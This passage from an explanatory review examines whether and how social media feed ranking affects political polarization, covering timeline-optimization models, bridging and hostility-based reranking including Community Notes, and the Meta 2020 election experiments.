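Each of these choices is open to question. X describes what people post about, which may differ from what they read, especially for people who rarely post. Retweets show which posts other users shared, not which ones the algorithm recommended. An innate opinion should be what a person would believe without influence from others, but the accounts someone follows may reflect years of that influence.

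For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also tried two simple rules. One gives every user more of the least controversial topics, and the other gives each user more of the topics whose authors lean furthest to the opposite side. The table shows the final index at θ = C = 0.1 as a percentage of its starting value. The last two rows show GDPM's best and worst results on 21 real networks with artificial opinions and timelines.

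| Network | GDPM | More opposing topics | More uncontroversial topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Small | 96.24% | 96.88% | 99.70% |
| X-Large | 93.44% | 94.37% | 99.74% |
| Themarker (artificial opinions) | 85.62% | 89.30% | 100% |
| Erdos992 (artificial opinions) | 94.34% | 94.97% | 100% |

On the two networks with estimated opinions, the index fell by a modest 3.8% and 6.6%. The simple rule of showing people opposing topics achieved more than four fifths of these reductions. A platform could therefore get most of the modeled benefit without the optimization, though it would still need to know every user's political opinion.

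These comparisons start from the index with the original timelines, not the index with no timeline. Zhu and colleagues proved that adding connections never raises P + D. In this model the timeline only adds connections, so no timeline, however partisan, can raise the index above its value without one. The model can therefore compare feeds, but it cannot show that a ranked feed has made a society more divided by this measure.

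Zhou and colleagues also varied θ from 0.05 to 0.2 and C from 0.1 to 0.4. The reduction grew with both, and GDPM still outperformed the two simple rules. A platform can choose θ but not C, which represents how strongly recommended posts influence people. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the values the researchers assumed for C.

The reduction was always larger on X-Large than on X-Small. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to X-Large having more connections per account. The scaling of A_X probably contributes too. Because A_X grows with W, setting C to 0.1 adds a weight of about 1 per account on X-Large but only about 0.2 on X-Small. A person's innate opinion has a weight of 1 on both networks, so the timeline influences opinions more on X-Large.

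In another test on X-Large, the algorithm was not allowed to change anyone's share of political topics. The index then fell only to 97.69%, about a third of the reduction achieved with all topics available, so a platform that left political content unchanged would lose most of the benefit.

### Why the algorithm promotes controversial topics

On X-Large, GDPM gave more space to topics whose authors leaned strongly to one side and less to topics whose authors averaged close to the center. The topics that gained the most were political, although the algorithm had no information about the topics' content. Many people would expect the opposite from a method for reducing polarization.

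The gradient explains the result. For any user, the average squared gap is the squared distance between the user and the topic's average author, plus the spread of authors around that average. Across all users, this distance is largest for topics whose average author is far from the center. One-sided topics can therefore lower the index the most, mainly when people on the other side see them.

Anna's timeline also shows why promoting uncontroversial topics does so little. The table shows how three possible changes affect the average squared gap between Anna and the authors she reads. A positive number means more contact across differences of opinion, which lowers the index in the model.

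| Change to Anna's timeline | Effect on the average squared gap |
|---|---|
| Move 10% from left-wing politics to right-wing politics | +0.100 |
| Move 10% from left-wing politics to sport | +0.025 |
| Move 10% from right-wing politics to sport | −0.075 |

Sport posts help a little if they replace posts that Anna already agrees with, but do three times as much harm if they replace posts from the other side. A rule that removes controversial topics for everyone makes both kinds of replacement, so the effects largely cancel out or the index even rises. The test results fit this explanation, though the exact rule is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues' main text describes taking space from the most controversial topics, while their pseudocode takes it from the least controversial ones.

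Zhou and colleagues also define "controversial" narrowly, as the distance between the average position of a topic's authors and the center. A topic with equal numbers of far-left and far-right authors has an average near zero, so by this measure it is as uncontroversial as sport. But the gradient differs between the two topics. If half of a topic's authors are at −0.5 and half at +0.5, Anna's average squared gap is 0.5, twice as large as for sport.

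The method works only if topics differ in their mix of authors, because otherwise moving space from one topic to another changes nothing. When Zhou and colleagues created artificial data, they first chose each topic's authors at random, and their algorithm could not reduce the index significantly. They then divided the range of opinions into three parts and drew all of a topic's authors from one part, to match the one-sided topics they had seen on X. The reductions of up to 14.4% come from this second version, so they depend on each topic's authors all being from the left, the right or the center.

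*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), another simulation, is more favorable to neutral content. It models users who like, dislike or ignore posts and whose opinions shift with what they watch. When the system can choose from only a few political stances, offering neutral content reduces polarization effectively. The two results may be compatible, because neutral posts help in Zhou and colleagues' model when they replace agreeable ones, and a recommender that learns from likes probably already shows users few opposing posts.

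### What simulated opinions cannot show

Like the earlier methods, GDPM assumes that opponents' posts pull readers toward the opponents' views. If the extra right-wing posts instead infuriated Anna and pushed her further left, the algorithm would have chosen the wrong posts.

Simulations that assume people respond differently can give the opposite result. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses language models to simulate 100 users. Polarization ended higher under all four recommendation methods tested than in a network where users interacted only with their neighbors. The average increases ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, from a baseline of 0.64. This was partly because recommendations showed users more posts in the same time, and the differences shrank when the number of posts was equal. It is also uncertain how well language models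 represent human behavior, but the contrast shows that results depend heavily on how users are assumed to respond.

Zhou and colleagues' model also gives each person a single opinion for all topics, so a conservative's post about sport pulls its reader to the right as strongly as a post about taxes does. The improvement that remains when political topics are frozen depends on this assumption, because it comes entirely from people changing each other's politics through posts about other subjects. Friendly contact over sport might well make partisans like each other more, but that would be a change in affective polarization, which the index does not measure.

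The starting point is also unrealistic. On X-Large, the average innate opinion of a topic's authors ranges from −0.65 to 0.65. After the modeled influence settles, but before any intervention, their average expressed opinion ranges only from −0.066 to 0.118. People chosen for their political activity, most with clear partisan leanings, end up almost in agreement, which does not resemble American politics. The intervention narrows the range further, to between −0.028 and 0.076. Some of this change probably comes from the assumption that authors are influenced as much as readers. The most popular authors tend to gain the most connection weight, so their audiences pull them toward the center.

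Users in the model read everything in their timeline and cannot scroll past a post, mute its author or leave the platform. The model therefore does not estimate how much engagement a company would lose by showing people more posts from the other side. It also does not estimate how long opinions would take to settle, or how a 6.6% fall in the index would translate to a feeling thermometer.

A real platform does not know its users' innate opinions, so newer work drops the assumption that it does. In *Online Minimization of Polarization and Disagreement via Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, Cinus, Kuroki and colleagues (2025) study a platform that has to learn about these opinions from the results of repeated interventions. They judge a method by its regret, the total amount by which its interventions fall short of the best possible one while it is still learning. This setup is more realistic, but the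 platform has to experiment on its users' opinions to learn them.

The other project changes how often users post and read their feeds. In the standard model, everyone states an opinion and hears their neighbors in every round, whereas on real platforms a small minority writes most of the posts. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (Theologis, Gionis and colleagues, 2026) gives each user one probability of posting and another of reading the feed in each round. Opinions then keep fluctuating around a stable average. The platform can raise or lower both probabilities, within a budget for the total change across all users.

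Theologis and colleagues tested this on six real networks with artificial opinions. On a YouTube network divided into two opposed camps, with an average change of up to 0.4 per user, the expected sum of polarization and disagreement fell 18%, from 0.1084 to 0.0894. Changing only who posts lowered it by 12%, and changing only who reads by 5%. Even random changes lowered it by 6%, because most users hardly ever posted at the start of the simulation and random changes let more of them be heard.

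Their algorithm tends to make users with extreme opinions post less and read more, and moderates post more. GDPM, by contrast, promotes the most partisan topics. A likely reason is that GDPM sets each timeline separately, so it can show right-wing posts mainly to left-wing readers. When a partisan user is made to post more, the extra posts reach all of that user's followers, many of whom may already agree. But a simple rule of quieting influential extremists and amplifying influential moderates was unreliable. On a network from the technology site Slashdot, again divided into two camps, it raised the index slightly, from 0.1011 to 0.1021. The network had no real moderates to amplify, so the rule gave more reach to the mildest members of each camp.

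## The case for changing which posts rise

In the opinion models, a right-wing post pulls Anna to the right by the same amount whether it explains a tax bill or calls her a traitor. Other researchers think the difference between explaining and insulting matters more than the author's politics. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) argue that feeds polarize people by showing them polarizing content, so an algorithm that promotes genuine political dialogue should do less harm than one that promotes demagoguery. They think earlier experiments may have had mixed results because they changed the sources people saw or restored chronological order, which affects hostile content only indirectly.

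If they are right, a platform can work with just a score for each post, added to the engagement score it already calculates, without knowing who influences whom.

### Adding a term to the ranking score

The simplest formula is

total score = engagement score + λ × societal score

The societal score is positive for posts that inform people or bridge divides and negative for hostile ones. The platform chooses the weight λ (lambda), and λ = 0 gives the ordinary feed. The scores below are invented.

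| Post | Engagement score | Societal score | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at the other party's voters | 0.60 | −0.8 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| A photo of a friend's dog | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A fair summary of a housing bill | 0.30 | +0.4 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

On engagement alone, the insult ranks first and the summary last. At λ = 0.2, the dog photo moves to the top, but the insult still ranks above the summary. The summary overtakes the insult only when λ passes 0.25, and the dog photo only when λ passes 0.5. A cautious platform that picks a small λ may therefore reduce the amount of politics in its feed without improving its quality. The formula doesn't determine the right λ, because the two scores measure different things.

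### Scoring hostility with a language model

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, propose taking the societal score from measures that social scientists have already tested. They call the result a societal objective function. Their own example uses eight attitudes from a large study of American partisans:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
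- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other side
- biased judgments about politicized facts

The original study measured these attitudes in people. Jia and colleagues instead rated how strongly a post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). For dislike of the other party, a post starts at 1 and gains a point for partisan name-calling and another for emotion or exaggeration. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24. To rate many posts, the researchers turned their rating instructions into prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's language model.

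Piccardi and colleagues use the same eight attitudes but a simpler rule. Their system picks out political posts and uses a language model to count how many of the eight each one expresses. It flags posts that express at least four and can move them down the feed without anyone having to choose a λ.

Other classifiers score posts for good qualities. One ranker that Stray and colleagues tested averages a post's scores for traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another starts with that average and subtracts the post's average score for traits such as insult and moral outrage.

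### The early laboratory test

Jia and colleagues tested their idea on PolitiFeed, a mock platform filled with 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023, which two of the researchers had rated by hand. In March 2023, they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds or to no feed at all. Those with a feed were asked to read 60 posts and spent an average of about seven minutes on the feed. All participants then rated the other party on the feeling thermometer. The researchers measured animosity as 100 minus this rating.

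| What participants saw | Animosity compared with the engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Hostile posts ranked last | −4.97 |
| Hostile posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | −4.48 |
| Hostile posts blurred behind a warning | −3.21 (not significant) |
| Balanced liberal and conservative content | −0.95 (not significant) |
| Chronological feed | −4.82 |
| No feed | −8.07 |

Ranking hostile posts last lowered animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, and participants spent as long on the feed and were at least as satisfied with it. Balancing posts from the left and right had almost no effect, which fits the view that the kind of post matters more than which side it comes from. However, the difference between the two feeds fell just short of statistical significance.

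The chronological feed did as well as the reranked one, and people who read nothing were the least hostile. The reranked feed therefore seems to have spared readers some of the harm of engagement ranking, without making them warmer than they would have been with no feed. The reductions were significant only among weak partisans, and no feed changed support for undemocratic practices. The blurred posts made participants more likely to see the platform as a threat to free speech.

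The researchers then checked whether GPT-4 could replace the human raters. On 200 posts not used to write the prompts, its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals, where 1 would mean an identical order. In June 2023, they repeated the experiment with 558 new participants. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the hand-rated feed and 69.3 with the GPT-4 feed, so the GPT-4 feed reduced animosity nearly as much as the hand-rated feed did.

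Effects on a real platform are likely to be smaller. PolitiFeed showed only political posts, while Jia and colleagues cite estimates that such posts make up about 2% of what people see on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. They also measured feelings immediately after participants read the feed. However, Piccardi and colleagues later found warmer feelings in a field trial on X too.

### Approval across groups

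A platform can also judge posts by who likes them. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Bridging-based ranking gives extra weight to signs that a post does this. They suggest that the most promising sign is diverse approval, meaning approval from people who usually disagree with each other. These people needn't agree with the post itself. A conservative might like a liberal's post about gun laws because it describes gun owners fairly.

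Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish bridging from simply showing people more posts from the other side, which they warn can make relations worse. They therefore disagree with Zhou and colleagues, whose timeline method works by increasing contact with opponents.

To measure diverse approval, a platform has to know which users usually disagree. Stray and colleagues avoided this by asking a language model whether both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post valuable. Community Notes, the best-known bridging system, infers who usually disagrees from users' past ratings.

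### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is X's fact-checking program, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note needed 84% helpful ratings to appear publicly, so a large enough partisan majority could get one published. In February 2022, the company switched to the algorithm described in the paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022).

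The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how lenient the user is, fᵤ is the user's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's slant. The product of fᵤ and fₙ is positive if the user and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the approval left after accounting for the other terms. The computer finds the values that best reproduce the known ratings, using a technique called matrix factorisation.

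The algorithm is not given users' political leanings. It assigns similar values of f to users who rate notes alike. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, allowing for two kinds of disagreement, and found that the larger was between left and right.

Once the users' values are known, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to its ratings. Each rating is a point, with the user's viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is the note's slant, and its height at viewpoint 0 is the intercept. Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1, and that everyone's ratings would average 0.5 on a typical note.

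| | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Total | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 80 | 4 | 84% | 0.1 |
| Bridging note | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the larger group's average is 0.5 above normal and the smaller group's is 0.3 below, so the line crosses the middle at 0.1. This intercept is below the 0.40 a note needs to appear, so the note fails under the new rule, though it would have passed under the old one. Another thousand identical ratings from the larger group would not help, because the line would still run through the same two averages.

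If only one side has rated a note, many lines fit equally well. The algorithm therefore penalizes large intercepts five times as heavily as large slants. If every rater has a viewpoint of −1 and calls the note helpful, the algorithm attributes about 0.4 of the extra approval to slant and only 0.08 to the intercept. The note stays hidden until people with other viewpoints approve of it.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. They also used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which may have inflated the result for the one they picked. In a later survey, which included some notes that scored too low to appear publicly, the reduction was 26%. Republicans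 in particular found the algorithm's choices more helpful than those of the older methods, by about 10 percentage points.

These results concern misinformation, but *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examined polarization among the volunteers themselves, comparing the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. A measure of how cleanly the volunteers split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so people disagreed more often but less along party lines. The study has no control group, and the pool of volunteers grew over the same period, although the pattern was similar among those active both before and after the switch.

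### Whose judgment the scores contain

Any hostility score depends on how someone defines hostility. Jia and colleagues count emotion against a post, which can penalize justified anger. Under their printed instructions for "support for undemocratic practices", a post gets the top rating only if it endorses such practices and also contains name-calling and emotion, and no rating covers a calm endorsement. On this attitude, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters no better than chance, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the rarity of such posts. Overall, GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with those of two researchers, which shows that it can reproduce their judgments but not that those judgments are right. Jia and colleagues also warn that a language model may misread how a particular community speaks.

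Like Narayanan, they reply that no feed is neutral. They add that people can inspect and change an explicit score, but this leaves open who should choose the values.

Approval-based scores don't require a definition of good content, and they can work in any language. Anyone can also reproduce the decisions of Community Notes from public code and data (*Rescuing Counterspeech*, 2024). But the designers still decide how many kinds of disagreement count. X's formula includes one. Andreou and Sirivianos found another, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement of this second kind, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

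Some notes may have gone unpublished because they were worse. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Gaming Consensus* that a formula with more dimensions might bridge differences in humor or writing style.

### Bland posts and majority views

A feed that rewards diverse approval could fill up with posts that almost everyone likes, such as pictures of puppies. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this risk and suggest combining diverse approval with other signals. Stray and colleagues' ranker addressed it by replacing posts on political or social issues only with other posts on such issues. Shared prejudice is a harder problem. If people on the left and right both dislike the same minority, a post attacking it may win approval from both. Ovadya and Thorburn say that platforms may need extra rules for such cases, which would bring back the judgments that approval-based scores were supposed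 to avoid.

Requiring broad approval also leaves many notes unpublished. By January 2025, only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes on X had helpful status, and 88.1% still needed more ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. A feed has to put something at the top, so it would probably use bridging as one term in a score rather than as a requirement for posts to appear.

A system built on agreement could also push people toward the majority. The formula itself doesn't do this, as the example with 80 and 20 raters shows. But in September 2022, X began rewarding volunteers whose ratings matched the final outcome, and new volunteers had to earn enough of these rewards before they could write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained moved closer to the center,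 from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41.

A few months earlier, Bertani and colleagues had treated a similar narrowing as a sign of less partisan behavior. But the ratings alone can't show whether people became fairer or just learned which answers the system rewards. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more influence to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they often disagree with the majority. In their tests, this weighting predicted new ratings better.

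### Manipulation

People who want attention will adapt to any ranking score. Bridging is harder to fake than popularity, because a crowd of identical accounts adds little. But coordinated accounts can pretend to disagree with one another. Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, simulated this on real data and found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median over the publication threshold.

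The simulation left out X's other safeguards, and the company has since added one. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from volunteers, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Manipulators cannot easily control which volunteers X asks. Language-model classifiers, by contrast, can be misled by writers who word their posts to fool them, and Jia and colleagues say any platform using one would need safeguards against this.

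### Use on platforms

Meta, TikTok and Google have followed X in using crowd-written notes. Selvam and colleagues report that Meta also uses matrix factorisation. These systems determine which notes appear beneath posts, not how posts rank in the feed. Platforms have been slower to use bridging for ranking. Leaked documents cited by Ovadya and Thorburn show that Facebook experimented with identifying positive exchanges between diverse users.

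X began a more direct test in June 2025. It asked a small group of users to rate ordinary posts that were starting to attract likes, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Users could say, for example, that a post was funny or made a meaningful point (Engadget, *X tests... centrism*). X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge, told Axios that the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues".

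X's main feed still relies on predicted engagement. In the formula that X published in 2026, a predicted like has the same weight whether or not the reader usually agrees with the author.

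## The case that feeds are a weak lever

The network planners and the content rankers both assume that a feed substantially affects how people feel about their political opponents. Skeptics accept that ranking determines what people see, but argue that hostility between the parties has older and larger causes, that politics takes up little of most people's feeds, and that partisan feelings rarely change much.

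### Causes outside the feed

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, writes in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that American affective polarization has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. He points out that it had already been growing for 20 years when social media arrived. Much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Americans also hear partisan argument on cable television and talk radio, which a new ranking formula would not change.

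Trends across countries also suggest that feeds are a weak lever. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tracked polarization in twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades. It rose fastest in the United States and fell in six countries. Social media spread in all twelve, so it cannot by itself explain why the trends diverged. It might still increase polarization in combination with something more particular to the United States, such as two evenly matched parties, and a comparison of twelve countries is too coarse to rule that out.

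Most users also see little politics. Nyhan and colleagues found that in the summer of 2020, with a presidential election approaching, political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American Facebook user saw, and news made up 6.7%. The average member of their control group saw 267 posts a day, so at the median share about 18 of those would have been political.

Partisan feelings are also hard to shift on purpose. In *Why depolarization is hard* (2025), Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood pooled published tests of treatments meant to make American partisans less hostile. The average gain was 5.4 points on the feeling thermometer, equal to about nine years of growth in the gap between the parties. But the gains faded within about two weeks, and repeating the treatments in new experiments didn't make the effect much larger or more durable. If the effect of a message written to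 reduce hostility fades that quickly, reordering posts seems unlikely to do better, although a platform has the advantage of being able to apply its change every day for years.

### Three experiments with Meta

In 2020, Meta agreed to alter the feeds of consenting American users around the presidential election so that outside academics could study the effects. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger calls the project the most ambitious social science of social media to date. Three of its experiments changed what the feed showed, each for about three months.

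Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, was lead author on two of the studies. In the first, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, and a random group got a chronological feed. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that this group spent much less time on the platforms. Some went to TikTok and YouTube instead, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), so they partly exchanged one ranked feed for another. The group also saw more political content on Facebook and Instagram, yet their affective polarization, views on issues and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

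The chronological feed also contained less material from like-minded sources overall than the algorithmic feed did. But Messing notes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that Facebook's algorithm showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. This is some evidence against the theory that ranking confines users to a partisan bubble.

In the second experiment, described in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group among about 23,000 Facebook users. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. Their polarization again did not detectably change, but they knew less about the news, because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

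Nyhan and colleagues ran the third experiment, which tested showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources. They pushed those sources down as far as they could without leaving some users with nearly empty feeds. The average participant went from 143 like-minded posts a day to 92. Most of the freed space went to sources in the political middle, whose share rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, and a smaller part went to sources on the other side. Users slightly offset the change because they were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

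The table compares what people saw on Facebook in the three experiments.

| Feed | From like-minded sources | From the other side | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.7% | 20.7% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | Untrustworthy sources up by more than two-thirds, uncivil posts down by almost half |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | Much less political news |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% | Uncivil posts down from 3.15% to 2.81% |

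### How small the effects must be

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or larger, and seven of their eight main estimates were within 0.03 of zero. The eighth, for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111. If that effect is real, people who saw fewer like-minded sources became slightly more consistent partisans.

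The study could also detect smaller effects on affective polarization than the general limit of 0.12 suggests. Before the results were weighted to represent all Facebook users, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.019, which is below the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues later achieved with their reranked feeds. For the participants, the fact that the two studies changed different things therefore explains the difference in results better than low precision does.

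There was also no sign that the average hid a strongly affected minority. None of 272 planned comparisons among subgroups showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. The subgroups were defined by traits such as ideology, digital literacy and the amount of politics in the feed.

Cunningham estimates that each of the three Facebook experiments changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by more than 35 times that amount over 40 years, though 0.03 is also roughly one year's growth.

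Other changes to the platforms had similar results. The same project removed political advertisements from the feeds of random groups among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no detectable effect on polarization. In a more drastic test described by Iyer, some of the 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users studied deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on affective and issue polarization were close to zero. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of a ranked feed does much to keep people hostile.

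Null results are not unique to Meta. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,965 users over about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly change affective polarization, although switching it on did change some opinions on current issues. X neither helped with the study nor had any say in it, so corporate influence cannot explain this result.

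### Slanted video recommendations

YouTube raises a different concern because each video leads to the next, so even a slight slant in the recommendations might build up. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

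In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video and then picked each later one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For a random half of them, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the other half, two did. They watched for 23 minutes on average.

The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose 12 points more conservative ones. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. The only two statistically significant shifts were in the same minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the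 right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations grow more and more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the two had the same effect on opinions. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the method could detect persuasion when it happened. In the real YouTube recommendations that the researchers collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones, which also doesn't fit the rabbit-hole idea.

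These treatments were mild, however. A slanted list differed from a balanced one by only one recommendation in four. Each person made at most four choices, so differences of 6 and 12 percentage points amount to about a quarter of a video and half a video, respectively. Liu and colleagues defend the short sessions by noting that other persuasion experiments in the same journal had a median exposure of 101 seconds and often found clear effects. They don't claim to have ruled out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small, especially susceptible group.

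### The emergency measures of 2020

The most serious dispute about the Meta project is over the ordinary feed it used for comparison. During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and coauthors did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less misinformation than usual.

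They used a separate Facebook dataset on how often people saw links to more than a thousand news sources. From election day, November 3, 2020, until March 8, 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than usual. They got similar results with a second set of source ratings. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the gap reported by Guess and coauthors, who found that the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's.

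If the measures caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been roughly 22% lower than the chronological feed's, not 41%. This correction is probably too large, because the drop overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment. It could also be wrong because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news outlets, while Guess and coauthors counted posts from accounts with repeated reports against them.

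*Science*, which had published the experiment, printed the criticism with an editorial. The journal said the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and coauthors had written in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Critics do not accept this as disclosure and object in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of the project's academics, that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

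Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they came to believe, so their finding does not show that the algorithm polarized anyone. But it does narrow the null result, which shows only that switching to a chronological feed did not reduce hostility compared with a ranked feed that Meta was trying to keep calm. A comparison with the usual feed might have turned out differently. In the other two experiments, both groups kept the ranking algorithm, so Meta's calming measures presumably affected both. Those comparisons are fair, but they also describe an unusual few months.

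Meta drew a broader conclusion. *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023), by the company's president of global affairs, presented the studies as further evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful affective polarization. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* called this a self-serving distortion. Meta could not block results, and the lead academics had the final word on the text. But Michael Wagner, the outside scholar appointed to evaluate the collaboration, concluded that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, though he judged the studies rigorous.

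Meta's influence on the research agenda matters for the skeptics' argument. The company did not let the researchers try new kinds of intervention, according to an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. They could remove something or go back to an older design, but they couldn't rank posts by hostility or by approval across party lines. The experiment on like-minded sources barely reduced hostility, with uncivil posts falling by about one a day.

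Supporters of reranking by content have a harder time explaining the chronological feed, which cut uncivil posts on Facebook by almost half but left affective polarization unchanged. They can answer that it also showed people more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which may have canceled out the benefit, and that uncivil posts made up only about 3% of the ordinary feed, or eight or nine a day. But that small share also supports the skeptics, because it means a feed has little hostility to remove.

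### One changed feed among millions

Only the participants' feeds changed, so a user with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking. Those friends' posts and reshares reflected what the algorithm had shown them. If ranking makes politicians, journalists and relatives more hostile, participants also encounter that hostility on television and in family conversations. The control group encounters it too, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure this effect.

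Time is another limit, since a three-month change to a feed may not undo ten years of influence. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture effects that had built up before the experiment began, although they found no difference between newer and longer-standing users. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and they warn that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good.

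Cunningham tries to quantify these gaps. By his account, the experiments reduced individual users' exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a month and a half, after the company had already cut back partisan material. He guesses that social media's total effect on the country is 10 to 20 times what such experiments would measure. On that guess, an effect of just under 0.03 standard deviations would become 0.3 to 0.6, about a quarter to a half of the growth in polarization since the 1980s.

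The multiplier is a rough judgment, and Cunningham thinks the experiments are too small to rule out that social media caused all of the growth in polarization. He still doubts that it caused most of it because of the long rise before social media, the role of television and radio, and the trends in other countries. He considers this evidence more informative than the experiments.

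## Does engagement ranking make polarization worse?

Cunningham's estimate covers social media as a whole, and people would argue about politics online under any feed. Critics of engagement-based ranking argue more narrowly that it shows users more divisive posts, and that these posts distort users' beliefs about other people and harden users' own attitudes. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, because a feed can fill up with angry posts without changing its readers' opinions.

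### What engagement ranking promotes

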